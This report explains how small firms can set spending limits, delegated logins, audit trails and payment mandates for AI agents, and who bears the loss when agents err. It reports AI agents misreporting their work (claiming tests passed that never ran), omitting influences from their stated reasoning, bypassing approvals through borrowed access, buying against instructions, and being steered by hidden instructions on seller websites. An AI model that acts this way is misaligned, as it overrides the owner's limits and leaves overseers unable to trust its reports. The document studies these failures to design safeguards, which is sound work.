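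It is not always obvious whether a limit is enforced or is only an instruction to the agent. Limits set on the bank's own website or on a company card are enforced, but a sentence in a box labelled "Instructions for your agent" is not. A setting on the vendor's website could be either, because ticking "Ask me above £500" might switch on a real block or only add a line to the agent's instructions. The owner should ask the vendor which it does, and then have the agent try a payment of £501.

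The system should check an agent's spending limit again just before the agent commits to a purchase, because the limit may have changed since it started work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent authorized to spend $20,000 on computer hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A cooling-off period after the agreement would give the buyer time to withdraw.

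A firm can also enforce the order of the steps, as the RPA platforms do when they call an agent partway through a fixed sequence. Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026) recommend this design in *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents*. The garden centre's software could, for instance, prevent the agent from scheduling a payment until someone has entered a delivery note, however confident the agent is about the bill.

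### A login and a card of its own

Firms often connect an agent through the owner's login because it is quick, but an agent with borrowed access can bypass approvals, as Amazon's Kiro did. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that common login systems assume a person is present and consenting, whereas an agent may act hours later and across several services. Firms work around this by letting the agent reuse a person's access or by giving it a permanent key with broad powers, and both destroy accountability. The key that the PocketOS agent found was permanent and had broad powers.

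*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more precise way to pass authority to an agent. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let someone connect a calendar app to an airline account without sharing a password. It would work at the garden centre as follows.

1. The owner logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms who people are.
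2. The owner registers the agent there, so that it has an identity of its own.
3. The owner signs a delegation token, a digital letter of authority that names the owner and the agent, lists what the agent may do, and gives an expiry date and a way to withdraw the permission.
4. When the agent contacts the bank, the bank checks the token before granting access.

The bank would then know it was dealing with the garden centre's agent, not the owner, and could refuse anything outside the token's terms. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would add the rule that nobody can pass on more authority than they hold, so a bookkeeper who can release £1,000 could not authorise an agent to release £5,000. The rule would do little to limit what an owner with unlimited authority could delegate, so the owner would still have to choose narrow permissions.

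Non-technical firms will find it awkward to write permissions precise enough for a computer to enforce, and plain English is too vague. South and colleagues also propose having a language model translate an instruction such as "let it read supplier invoices but not payroll" into exact permissions, which a person then reviews. They concede that the reviewer may miss a subtle mistake in the translation. A bookkeeper would be more likely to catch one if the system displayed the permissions as a list of folders and actions.

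These proposals are for the companies that build banking and accounting systems. A garden centre cannot implement them, but it can get much of the same effect with ordinary tools. Many accounting programs let a firm create an extra user with restricted rights. The firm can also give the agent a company card with a low limit, or a separate bank account that the owner tops up each week. If that account has no overdraft, the agent cannot lose more than the balance.

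A checklist from the accounting profession suits a small firm better than a technical standard does. In INTHEBLACK, the magazine of the accounting body CPA Australia, the business professor David Lee Kuo Chuen calls for a "delegation-of-authority" model, which treats an agent somewhat like an employee with signing powers. Each finance agent that can take significant actions would have an identity, a human sponsor, a permitted purpose, a financial limit, approved tools, an expiry date and a means of revocation. A named person would also have to approve anything material, irreversible or addressed to outsiders, including the release of payments. This is stricter than the table above, under which the agent can pay small bills without approval.

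The garden centre's whole record could fit on a card. The agent has its own login, and the bookkeeper is its sponsor. It may pay bills for stock and overheads, up to £500 each and £1,500 a day in total, using the invoice mailbox, the purchase ledger and the bank's payment screen. Its access ends on 31 March unless the owner renews it.

The expiry date is there in case the firm stops using an agent and forgets to remove its access. The Fortune 500 company in the study of office bots similarly lost count of its bots. When the permission expires, access ends unless someone decides that the firm still needs the agent.

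The owner must be able to revoke the agent's access without relying on the agent, since it may carry on after its user types "stop". The card should say how to remove the agent's login at the bank and whom to phone if the website is down. Removing the login may not cancel payments the agent has already scheduled, so the owner should check those too.

### How much could the firm lose before someone looks?

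Limits on single payments can give false comfort. Take an American building-supplies merchant whose agent may pay up to $2,000 at a time without approval, which sounds modest. The bank accepts up to 50 payments a day from the agent, and the bookkeeper goes through them every five days. If the agent begins sending money to the wrong place just after a check, the most it can lose before the next one is

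$2,000 × 50 payments × 5 days = $500,000.

A cap on the day's total changes the result far more than a slightly lower limit per payment would.

| Limits on the agent | Most it can pay in a day | Days between checks | Largest loss before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per payment and 50 payments a day | $100,000 | 5 | $500,000 |
| $2,000 per payment and $10,000 a day | $10,000 | 5 | $50,000 |
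| $2,000 per payment and $10,000 a day | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

The daily cap also prevents an agent from getting around the payment limit by splitting one large payment into several small ones, but only if the bank enforces the cap.

These figures are ceilings, and most failures would cost much less, but they assume that every check succeeds. If the bookkeeper has only an even chance of spotting the problem each day, she will need two checks on average, and the expected loss under the tightest arrangement doubles to $20,000. It may be higher still, because someone who overlooks a false supplier on Monday may well overlook it again on Tuesday. If the agent can pay on weekends and nobody checks between Friday morning and Monday morning, the gap is three days and the ceiling is $30,000.

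Delaying payments can reduce the loss more than checking them more often. If each payment is held for two days and the bookkeeper reads the list of pending payments every day, she can cancel any wrong payment she recognises before the money leaves the bank. Suppliers seldom mind the delay if the agent schedules the bill two days earlier.

The calculation covers only payments. It leaves out a contract the agent accepts by email, a customer list it sends to a stranger, and the cost of a supplier who stops delivering because the agent never paid. For actions like these, the firm has to withhold permission or require approval.

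### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

A firm buys an agent to save work, and each approval the agent needs adds some of that work back. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants but requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026) objects in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that such an agent is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Constant requests may also add little safety, because of approval fatigue.

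In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept the objection but still see a role for people. They argue that reviewing every action defeats the point of having an agent, while looking only at overall patterns can reveal harm too late. They propose that people set the rules and stopping conditions before the agent starts, then inspect its work afterwards and refine the rules. Their argument is philosophical and they do not test it, but the garden centre shows how it could work. The agent pays 90 of the 120 monthly bills alone, and the bookkeeper concentrates on the 30 that involve most of the money.

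The limits on what an agent may do without asking can also change. In Holmström's description, an agent earns freedom in stages and can lose it again. It starts by writing drafts that a person sends, then takes narrow actions under set conditions, and later handles whole classes of routine work. Firms should base these changes on the agent's record. Bryan Sng, who co-founded a company that sells an accounting agent, tells INTHEBLACK that firms should reduce oversight when they have evidence of reliability, "not just because three months have passed".

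Three months without an error is weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. If an agent handles *n* bills without an error, a common statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n* for its error rate, with 95% confidence. For an agent that handled 270 bills over three months, the error rate could still be about 1.1%, or roughly one wrong bill a month. This estimate assumes that someone checked all 270 bills properly and that future bills will be much like past ones.

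*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), a test of agents that spend money, shows why the kind of work matters as much as the quantity. It gave twelve models 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models passed 79 tasks each and made no payment or budget errors, which supports the view that the best agents could handle small purchases alone.

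Other models did well on some kinds of task and badly on others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks about keeping to a budget but only 7 of the 26 with dishonest sellers. When a seller asked it to pay again for data it had already bought, it paid all nine times, while Claude Opus 5.5, from the same developer, refused all nine times. A firm could watch Sonnet keep to its budget for months and learn little about how it handles a duplicate bill.

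Chen and colleagues recommend basing an agent's spending authority on its measured performance, and checking receipts and prices before each payment. Their test purchases were tiny, each model attempted each task once, and they tested the models through a service their own company runs, so a firm can't use the scores to forecast its own bills. But two models from the same developer performed differently, which suggests that an update could change how an agent performs. If the vendor replaces the model inside an agent, the record that justified its wider authority belongs to the old model, and the firm has reason to tighten the limits until the new model has its own record.

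Firms may find it harder to take authority back than to grant it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, warns that pressure to produce more steadily raises the level of delegation. It recommends keeping a register of what the team has delegated, at what level and with what error rate, and treating a return to human work as routine and free of stigma. At the garden centre, this could mean agreeing beforehand that after one payment to a wrong account, every payment will need approval again for a month. The owner then does not have to argue for the change in a busy week in May, when the agent is most useful.

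### Decisions that no spending limit captures

An agent can obey every limit and still do something its owner would never have agreed to. Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised the spending, and the airline and hotel supplied what the agent ordered. Wagman concludes that authorising an agent to spend money does not authorise it to exercise judgement.

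In *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, Umoh reports that Mastercard's technology chief, Ed McLaughlin, wants to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy. The article notes that an agent could still book a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date without exceeding its budget.

The duplicate charges in the benchmark were a small-scale version of this. In one published example, Sonnet paid a tenth of a cent twice for the same document, and no sensible spending limit would have stopped the second payment. A rule against paying the same invoice number twice would stop many such errors at a real firm. Some business judgement can become a rule like this once somebody puts it into words. Wagman suggests "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", and the garden centre might add "no bedding plants after August" or "pay nothing to a supplier we are in dispute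 with".

The accounting system should enforce such a rule where it can. For example, the bookkeeper could mark the disputed supplier "on hold" so that no payment goes through. Rules the system cannot enforce have to go into the agent's written instructions. As South and colleagues acknowledge, plain language can express nuances that formal permissions cannot, though it is too unreliable to be the only safeguard. The written instructions could, for instance, tell the agent to prefer peat-free compost unless the price difference is unreasonable. If the agent applies that instruction badly, the weekly £300 limit contains the damage.

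Instructions leave out some reasons because the owner has never had to state them. Suppose the agent finds that another approved grower sells the same lavender for 8% less. Switching would meet every rule on amount and recipient. But the current grower let the garden centre pay late during a bad spring, and the owner means to stay loyal. An employee of ten years would know that, but the agent would know only if someone had written it down. The owner might not think to do so until the agent had already switched.

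## What records show what an agent did and why?

An owner who finds that the agent has switched growers will want to know when, on whose authority and why. The answers depend on what the firm's systems recorded at the time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five questions that an audit trail should answer: what happened, in what context, whether the action followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. The paper also distinguishes listing an action from recording enough to reconstruct it. An entry that reads "supplier record updated" lists a change but is of little use without the old and new details.

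### A $4,800 payment to the wrong account

Suppose the American building-supplies merchant buys timber from a local sawmill. On Monday the merchant receives a forged email in the sawmill's name, announcing a new bank account. The agent has permission to edit supplier records, which it should not have, and enters the new account. On Thursday it prepares a $4,800 payment for a genuine invoice. The payment is above the agent's $2,000 limit, so the bookkeeper has to approve it. She does, because the supplier's name and the amount look right. Three weeks later the sawmill phones to ask for its money.

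A usable audit trail would contain six kinds of record, including tool calls, which are the requests the agent sends to other software.

| Record | What it proves here | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction in force | The owner had told the agent to keep supplier details up to date | Whether the agent exceeded its authority or used authority the firm had given it |
| The documents the agent read | The new account number came from Monday's email, whose sender's address differs from the sawmill's by one letter | Whether a fraudster supplied the number, or the agent misread or invented it |
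| The model and settings in force | The vendor had not changed the model since January, and the approval limit was $2,000 | Whether an update or an altered limit played a part |
| Each tool call and its result | At 10:14 on Monday the agent's login replaced the account ending 4471 with one ending 9032 | Who or what made the change, and when |
| The approval and the approver | The bookkeeper consented on Thursday, on a screen that did not mention the new account | Whether anyone consented, and whether she could have spotted the problem |
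| The effect on the ledger and the bank account | The ledger marks the invoice as paid, and $4,800 went to the account ending 9032 | Whether the money left the firm, and where it went |

Even all six together do not prove that the email was forged. Proof requires the sawmill to confirm that it never sent the email and never received the money.

A single gap in a log can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the firm requires someone to phone a supplier before the supplier's bank details change. If the log has no place to record the call, nobody can tell from it whether anyone followed the rule, however long the log is. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third possible audit result, alongside compliance and violation.

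Failed attempts also belong in the log. The bank might have warned that the name on the new account did not match the sawmill's, and the agent might have submitted the payment again under a different name. A log of only successful actions would show the second payment but not the warning or the first attempt. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools rarely represent retries, approvals and handovers between agents as distinct stages.

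*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for the companies that develop agents to log inputs, tool calls and results, and to give users a way to inspect the logs. It calls for the firms that deploy agents to configure the logging for their own circumstances and to protect the logs. A building-supplies firm with no engineers will probably depend on its vendor for both.

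### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The bookkeeper could ask the agent what happened. The agent might answer that the sawmill had announced a new account and that it had verified the details before paying, even if it never verified them.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs of their work in 5,115 sessions with real developers. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code as in other sessions, so a report's completeness is a poor indicator of whether the code needs changes.

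Some of the claims were unsupported. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had run none. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log showed no such step. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. If bookkeeping agents behave similarly, one that planned to check an account and then skipped the step might still report the check. The study covers only coding agents. It gives no reliable rate of false claims because the language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to judge the claims was much more lenient towards the agents than a person was.

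An agent's account of its reasons is harder to check than its account of its actions, because no log records the reasons independently. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a usually correct user believes the answer is B. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering but mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no reliable difference.

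When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and left them out of their explanations. But the question was leading, and when Mehta instructed the models to look for hints, they reported one in 68.2% of trials where there was none. Their later answers may be no more reliable than their original explanations. A model may also have noticed a hint and rightly ignored it, in which case leaving it out did little harm.

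These were the models of December 2025, and they ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 57% for Qwen3-235B, although Mehta ran far fewer trials with Qwen than with the others. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment with the same general finding, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. It also describes models that make a mistake in their written steps and still reach the right answer, so they must have used reasoning that the steps do not show.

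*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reasonably objects that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, since no short account can cover everything that influenced an answer. But the explanation still doesn't help the bookkeeper much if it leaves out the forged email.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a better case for keeping agents' stated reasons. Doctors' case notes are also self-reported, and hospitals find them useful, partly because others can compare them with what happened. The bookkeeper can likewise treat the agent's explanation as something to check. If the agent says it verified the account, she can look for the email or phone call.

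A more dependable way to find out why an agent acted is to change one thing and run the task again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this automatically. In one example, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software renamed two labels in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped another AI system predict the results of such experiments, so a vendor with access to that activity may not find the reason there either.

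The building-supplies firm's vendor could rerun the agent on Monday's email without a sentence such as "our old account is frozen, please update today", and see whether it still changes the account details. The vendor would need the original email, the agent's instructions and settings, and the same version of the model. The firm should want those records kept, even though they don't show on their own why the agent acted as it did.

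### Evidence the agent did not write

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call an agent's work verifiable only if people can check it against evidence outside the model's narrative. A bank statement meets that test because the bank produces it and the agent cannot edit it.

The statement shows which account received the $4,800 but not who owns it. The sawmill can confirm that the account is not its own if the bookkeeper phones it on a number the firm already had. If she replies to Monday's email instead, she will reach the fraudster, who will confirm the new details. Suppliers' monthly statements provide the same check routinely, because an invoice that the ledger marks as paid will still appear on them as owing if the money went elsewhere.

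The accounting program's change history is much better evidence than the agent's summary because the program writes it automatically. Its reliability still depends on the program's permissions, since an agent with an administrator's login might be able to alter it.

### How records become hard to alter

Nian and colleagues grade records by how well they resist tampering. An ordinary spreadsheet has no resistance, because anyone with access can change a line without leaving a trace. An append-only log allows new entries but prevents anyone from deleting or reordering old ones.

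A hash-chained log makes edits to past entries detectable. A program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the text of each entry, and changing even one digit produces a different code. Each new entry includes the code of the entry before it. If somebody edits Monday's entry so that the bookkeeper's login appears to have changed the sawmill's account, the edited entry's code will no longer match the one stored in the next entry, and a simple check will reveal the mismatch. Someone who controlled the whole log could hide the edit by recalculating every later code, so it helps if an outsider holds a copy of a recent one.

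In a signed log, the company that keeps the record also signs the entries with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures without having to trust the system that produced the log. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. In their tests, checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record of it added only a small delay, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

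A signature on a log entry proves only that nobody changed the entry later. An agent could write "supplier verified" in a signed log without having verified the supplier.

A firm without engineers can get some of the same protection by downloading the agent's log every month and sending a copy to its outside accountant. At least one copy should be kept where the vendor cannot access it, because Fujitsu was able to alter branch accounts in the Horizon system.

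### What a signed mandate settles

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a shared way for buyers, sellers and payment companies to record what an agent had permission to buy. Google later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). According to the alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group now developing its payment specifications.

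The main document in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is the mandate, a digital record of the buyer's permission with a signature that reveals any later change. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the seller. A payment mandate authorises payment for that purchase and goes to the companies that handle the money. Both types of mandate result in signed receipts.

Suppose the building-supplies firm's agent is buying nails online. If the owner is present, she sees the final basket on a screen that no language model controls, and signs it. If she will be away, she signs limits in advance, such as framing nails for no more than $600. The agent later signs the order with its own key, and the seller's software checks that the order falls within her limits.

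A signed mandate helps if the wrong nails arrive. An earlier version of AP2 discusses similar disputes. If the owner signed a basket that contained roofing nails, the mandate shows that she approved the mistake. If she signed only a limit that named framing nails, comparing it with the order shows the agent's error. Without a mandate, the owner, the vendor and the seller might each give a different account of what she asked for.

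A purchase can comply with the mandate and still be foolish, for instance if the firm already has a year's supply of framing nails. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 gives strong guarantees about what an agent executes but does not constrain how it decides. A hidden instruction on a seller's website could steer the agent's choice without invalidating any signature.

The mandate does not determine who must refund the money either. The current specification does not cover dispute resolution, and under the earlier version each payment network would define its own liability rules. Depending on what the owner signed, a card company could treat the mandate as proof that the buyer consented or that the agent broke its limits, and would then apply its own rules.

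AP2 would probably not have covered the $4,800 payment if the firm paid by bank transfer. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an initial version for credit and debit cards, with real-time bank transfers planned for later. AP2 might have made the fraud harder if it had applied, because the seller also has to sign the order, so the thief would have had to impersonate the sawmill in the payment system as well as by email.

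### Who holds the logs

Different companies hold the records of that payment. The email provider has the forged message, the vendor has a log of the agent's tool calls, the accounting company has the changed supplier record, and the bank has a record of the transfer. The model developer may also have a copy of what the model read and wrote.

In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer's records show an order from the customer's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction. Luitel proposes giving each task a temporary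 reference that every company involved stores with its own records. A cruder option for the building-supplies firm is to have its agent put the invoice number in every payment reference, note and approval request.

Records are also useless if they are deleted before anyone needs them. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep evidence or how a customer can retrieve it. The sawmill learned of its problem after three weeks, and a vendor that deletes detailed logs after 14 days would no longer have them. The firm's accountant may not ask about a transaction until more than a year later. The law also requires some records to be kept, whatever the vendor's usual practice.

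Before buying an agent, the owner should ask how long the vendor keeps the full log, whether it includes documents and settings as well as actions, and whether the firm can still download it after cancelling. To test the answers, the bookkeeper can pick a payment she remembers, export its records and try to trace it from the invoice to the bank without the vendor's help. If she needs a programmer to read the file, the firm has a copy of the log but cannot readily use it. The export will contain bank details and private emails, so it needs as much protection as the payroll records.

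### Does full logging amount to oversight?

Logs are hard to read partly because engineers design them for other engineers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample format for recording how one agent passes a task to another. It has fields for the time, the identities of both agents, the task number, the skill used, the permissions, the duration, the outcome and any error code. These fields would help a programmer find a fault, but the format has no dedicated field for a supplier, an amount or a bank account.

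| Entry in a technical log | The same event in business terms |
|---|---|
| Monday 10:14:07, task 88213, "update_vendor", completed, 412 ms | The agent changed the sawmill's bank account from one ending 4471 to one ending 9032. The new number came from an email. The records show no phone call to the sawmill. |
| Thursday 09:02:51, task 88497, "create_payment", completed, 655 ms | The agent prepared a payment of $4,800 to the sawmill's new account. The firm has never paid this account before. |

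The technical log lists the fraudulent change as "completed" because the software did what the agent asked. The business version gives the bookkeeper a reason to call and check. Ordinary code should assemble the business version from the stored records, because a version written by the language model would be another of the agent's own accounts. The bookkeeper should also be able to click from each line to the underlying entry. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) similarly recommends different reports for users, auditors and developers, all tied to the same source record.

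Even with better reports, logging would not amount to oversight. Nian and colleagues are right that nobody can hold an agent to account without records, and the bookkeeper can also learn from a log which of last month's bills she should have refused. But the log of the $4,800 payment contained the false account number from Monday morning, and nobody looked at it before Thursday, so even a complete, signed and readable log would not have saved any of the money.

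Reading every entry is unrealistic. If an agent took 59 steps over each bill, the median for the coding sessions, the garden centre's 120 bills a month would produce about 7,000 entries. Mitchell and colleagues add that the details of an agent's work are dense and spread across components that can change or disappear, so in practice it may be impossible to answer a simple question such as why the agent chose a particular tool.

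Shi and DiFranzo checked 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers, for several things that oversight requires. Records of what the agent did were clearly shown in 37. Only six clearly showed where someone could stop the agent before it acted, four described a check independent of the agent, two explained how to recover from an error, and one described a way for affected people to challenge the result. The researchers chose documents rich in technical detail, and a company may have controls that it does not publish, so the counts do not show how many products lack these controls. But the counts suggest that a buyer will find it much easier to learn what a product logs than how to stop it.

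Shi and DiFranzo describe a log as evidence in a procedure for holding someone to account, and that procedure still needs a person who can question what happened and require a correction. At the building-supplies firm, it could start with any log entry showing a change to a supplier's bank details. Each such change would trigger an alert to the bookkeeper and a hold on payments to that supplier until she had phoned to check. She would have had from Monday to Thursday to find out that the sawmill had not changed its account.

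## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake?

The $4,800 payment went to the wrong account, so the sawmill is still waiting for its money. Paying a fraudster does not normally settle a debt to a supplier, so unless the bank can recall the transfer, the building-supplies merchant will pay for the timber twice. As PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, software has no legal personhood in the United States, so the agent can neither own property nor owe damages, and the loss has to fall on a person or company.

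A supplier or customer will usually seek compensation from the firm first, because that is who they dealt with. The firm can then try to recover its loss from the agent's vendor. Different rules govern the two disputes, and the firm can lose both.

### Why the firm usually has to honour what its agent did

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

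In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

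The decision is a limited precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, so the decision leaves open whether such terms could have protected it.

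The chatbot in *Moffatt* only gave information. The United States has more direct rules for software that buys and sells, and they long predate language models. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to electronic records, without human review. One of its examples is a carmaker's computer that automatically orders parts from a supplier's computer.

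According to the introduction to the Act, the actions of electronic agents bind the people who use them, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. Under the Massachusetts General Court's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So if a merchant's agent orders 2,000 sheets of plywood instead of 200, the merchant cannot cancel merely because nobody at the firm saw the order. The drafters reasoned that an electronic agent is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results.

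The merchant may still have other arguments. A court can sometimes release a firm from a contract it made by mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. A wholesaler that has sold the merchant 200 sheets every month for six years might have had reason to suspect that an order for 2,000 was a mistake. The wholesaler's position would also be weaker if it knew the agent had no authority to place such a large order. For this reason, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends that companies offering purchasing agents use protocols that show sellers how much authority an agent has.

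The Act gives more protection to people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. Suppose a customer types 100 instead of 10 into the merchant's ordering agent, which never shows a confirmation screen. The customer can undo the order if they report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions to return the goods and do not use them. The merchant cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions.

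The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the same rule may help people whose own purchasing agents make mistakes. That seems optimistic, because the rule covers errors that an individual makes with "the electronic agent of another person", and the Act's official comments leave errors by the software itself mainly to the ordinary law of mistake.

The drafters foresaw programs that might "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to decide how to treat them. According to the official comments, the intention behind an automated contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. Proskauer also points out that this assumes the programmer and the user want much the same thing, when a developer could program an agent to favour sellers it has a commercial deal with. A court might then hesitate to treat the purchase as one the user intended. Lawyers can make these arguments,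 but a firm would be unwise to rely on them when deciding what its agent may order.

### What the firm can get back from the vendor

According to Proskauer, courts will probably look first at the vendor's terms of service when an agent causes a loss. The terms for early devices with AI agents generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to indemnify the vendor, which means covering its losses. If a homeowner sued the vendor over something the agent did for the merchant, such a clause could make the merchant pay the vendor's legal bill.

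Indemnities can also protect customers. In 2023 the major providers of generative AI began promising to cover customers sued for copyright infringement over AI output. These promises don't cover the loss when an agent places a wrong order, but they show that competition can improve vendors' terms.

A liability cap limits the total the vendor will pay, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Many contracts also exclude lost profit, the money a customer would have made had the software worked. Some require the customer to review the agent's output, which lets the vendor argue that the customer caused the loss by not checking.

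Suppose the merchant pays its vendor $500 a month. A builder emails a request for roof trusses. The agent misreads the span and orders trusses made to the wrong measurements. The agent's $2,000 limit covers only payments, so it does not stop the order. The builder cancels the job, and the merchant loses $60,000.

| Part of the loss | Amount | Effect of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Trusses that fit no other building | $38,000 | The merchant can claim it, up to the cap |
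| Storage, disposal and staff time | $9,000 | The merchant can probably claim it, up to the cap |
| Profit on the cancelled job | $13,000 | The contract excludes it |

The exclusion reduces the claim to $47,000, and the cap of one year's fees reduces it further to $6,000. The merchant bears the other $54,000, or 90% of the $60,000 loss.

The merchant may not recover even the $6,000. It must first show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult if the vendor promised only to keep the service running, not that the agent would read emails correctly. If the merchant started using the agent two months ago and the cap counts only fees already paid, it can recover at most $1,000. A lawyer could easily cost more than that. Even if the model caused the misreading, the merchant probably has no contract with the model developer to sue under.

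Courts do not enforce every such clause. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that terms placing all responsibility on the user may be unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court refuses to apply them. Proskauer adds that online terms can also fail if the provider did not make them visible enough. Courts are usually more willing to protect consumers from such terms than businesses, however small. English law lets a business challenge another's standard terms as unreasonable, so the garden centre could argue that the clause should not apply, but it would have to pay for legal help to do so.

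### When an outsider sues the vendor

A vendor's contract with a firm does not necessarily protect the vendor from lawsuits by other people. In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, but not the employers that had rejected him. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected every time, often within minutes.

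*Mobley v. Workday* depends on the legal meaning of "agent", a person or company that acts for another. American employment discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, making it their agent. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the claims of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

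Lin also explained that this reasoning would not cover vendors whose products take no part in deciding whom to hire. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes the court's example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is, for that reason, not the employer's agent. Workday's tools, however, allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

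The law of agency normally requires the principal to control the agent, but employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang argues that the right to control is enough, even if an employer never uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule a rejection. That argument would make the vendor answerable to applicants, but the employer could also have used these powers to prevent the harm.

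In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard at this early stage is easy to meet. More than 15,000 people have since joined. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Lin refused most of Workday's latest request to dismiss the claims, although Duane Morris describes the issues in that ruling as mainly procedural.

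In the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the applicants' request for nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The company calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions, and argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the great majority of the 15,000. It also points out that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence either way, since most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

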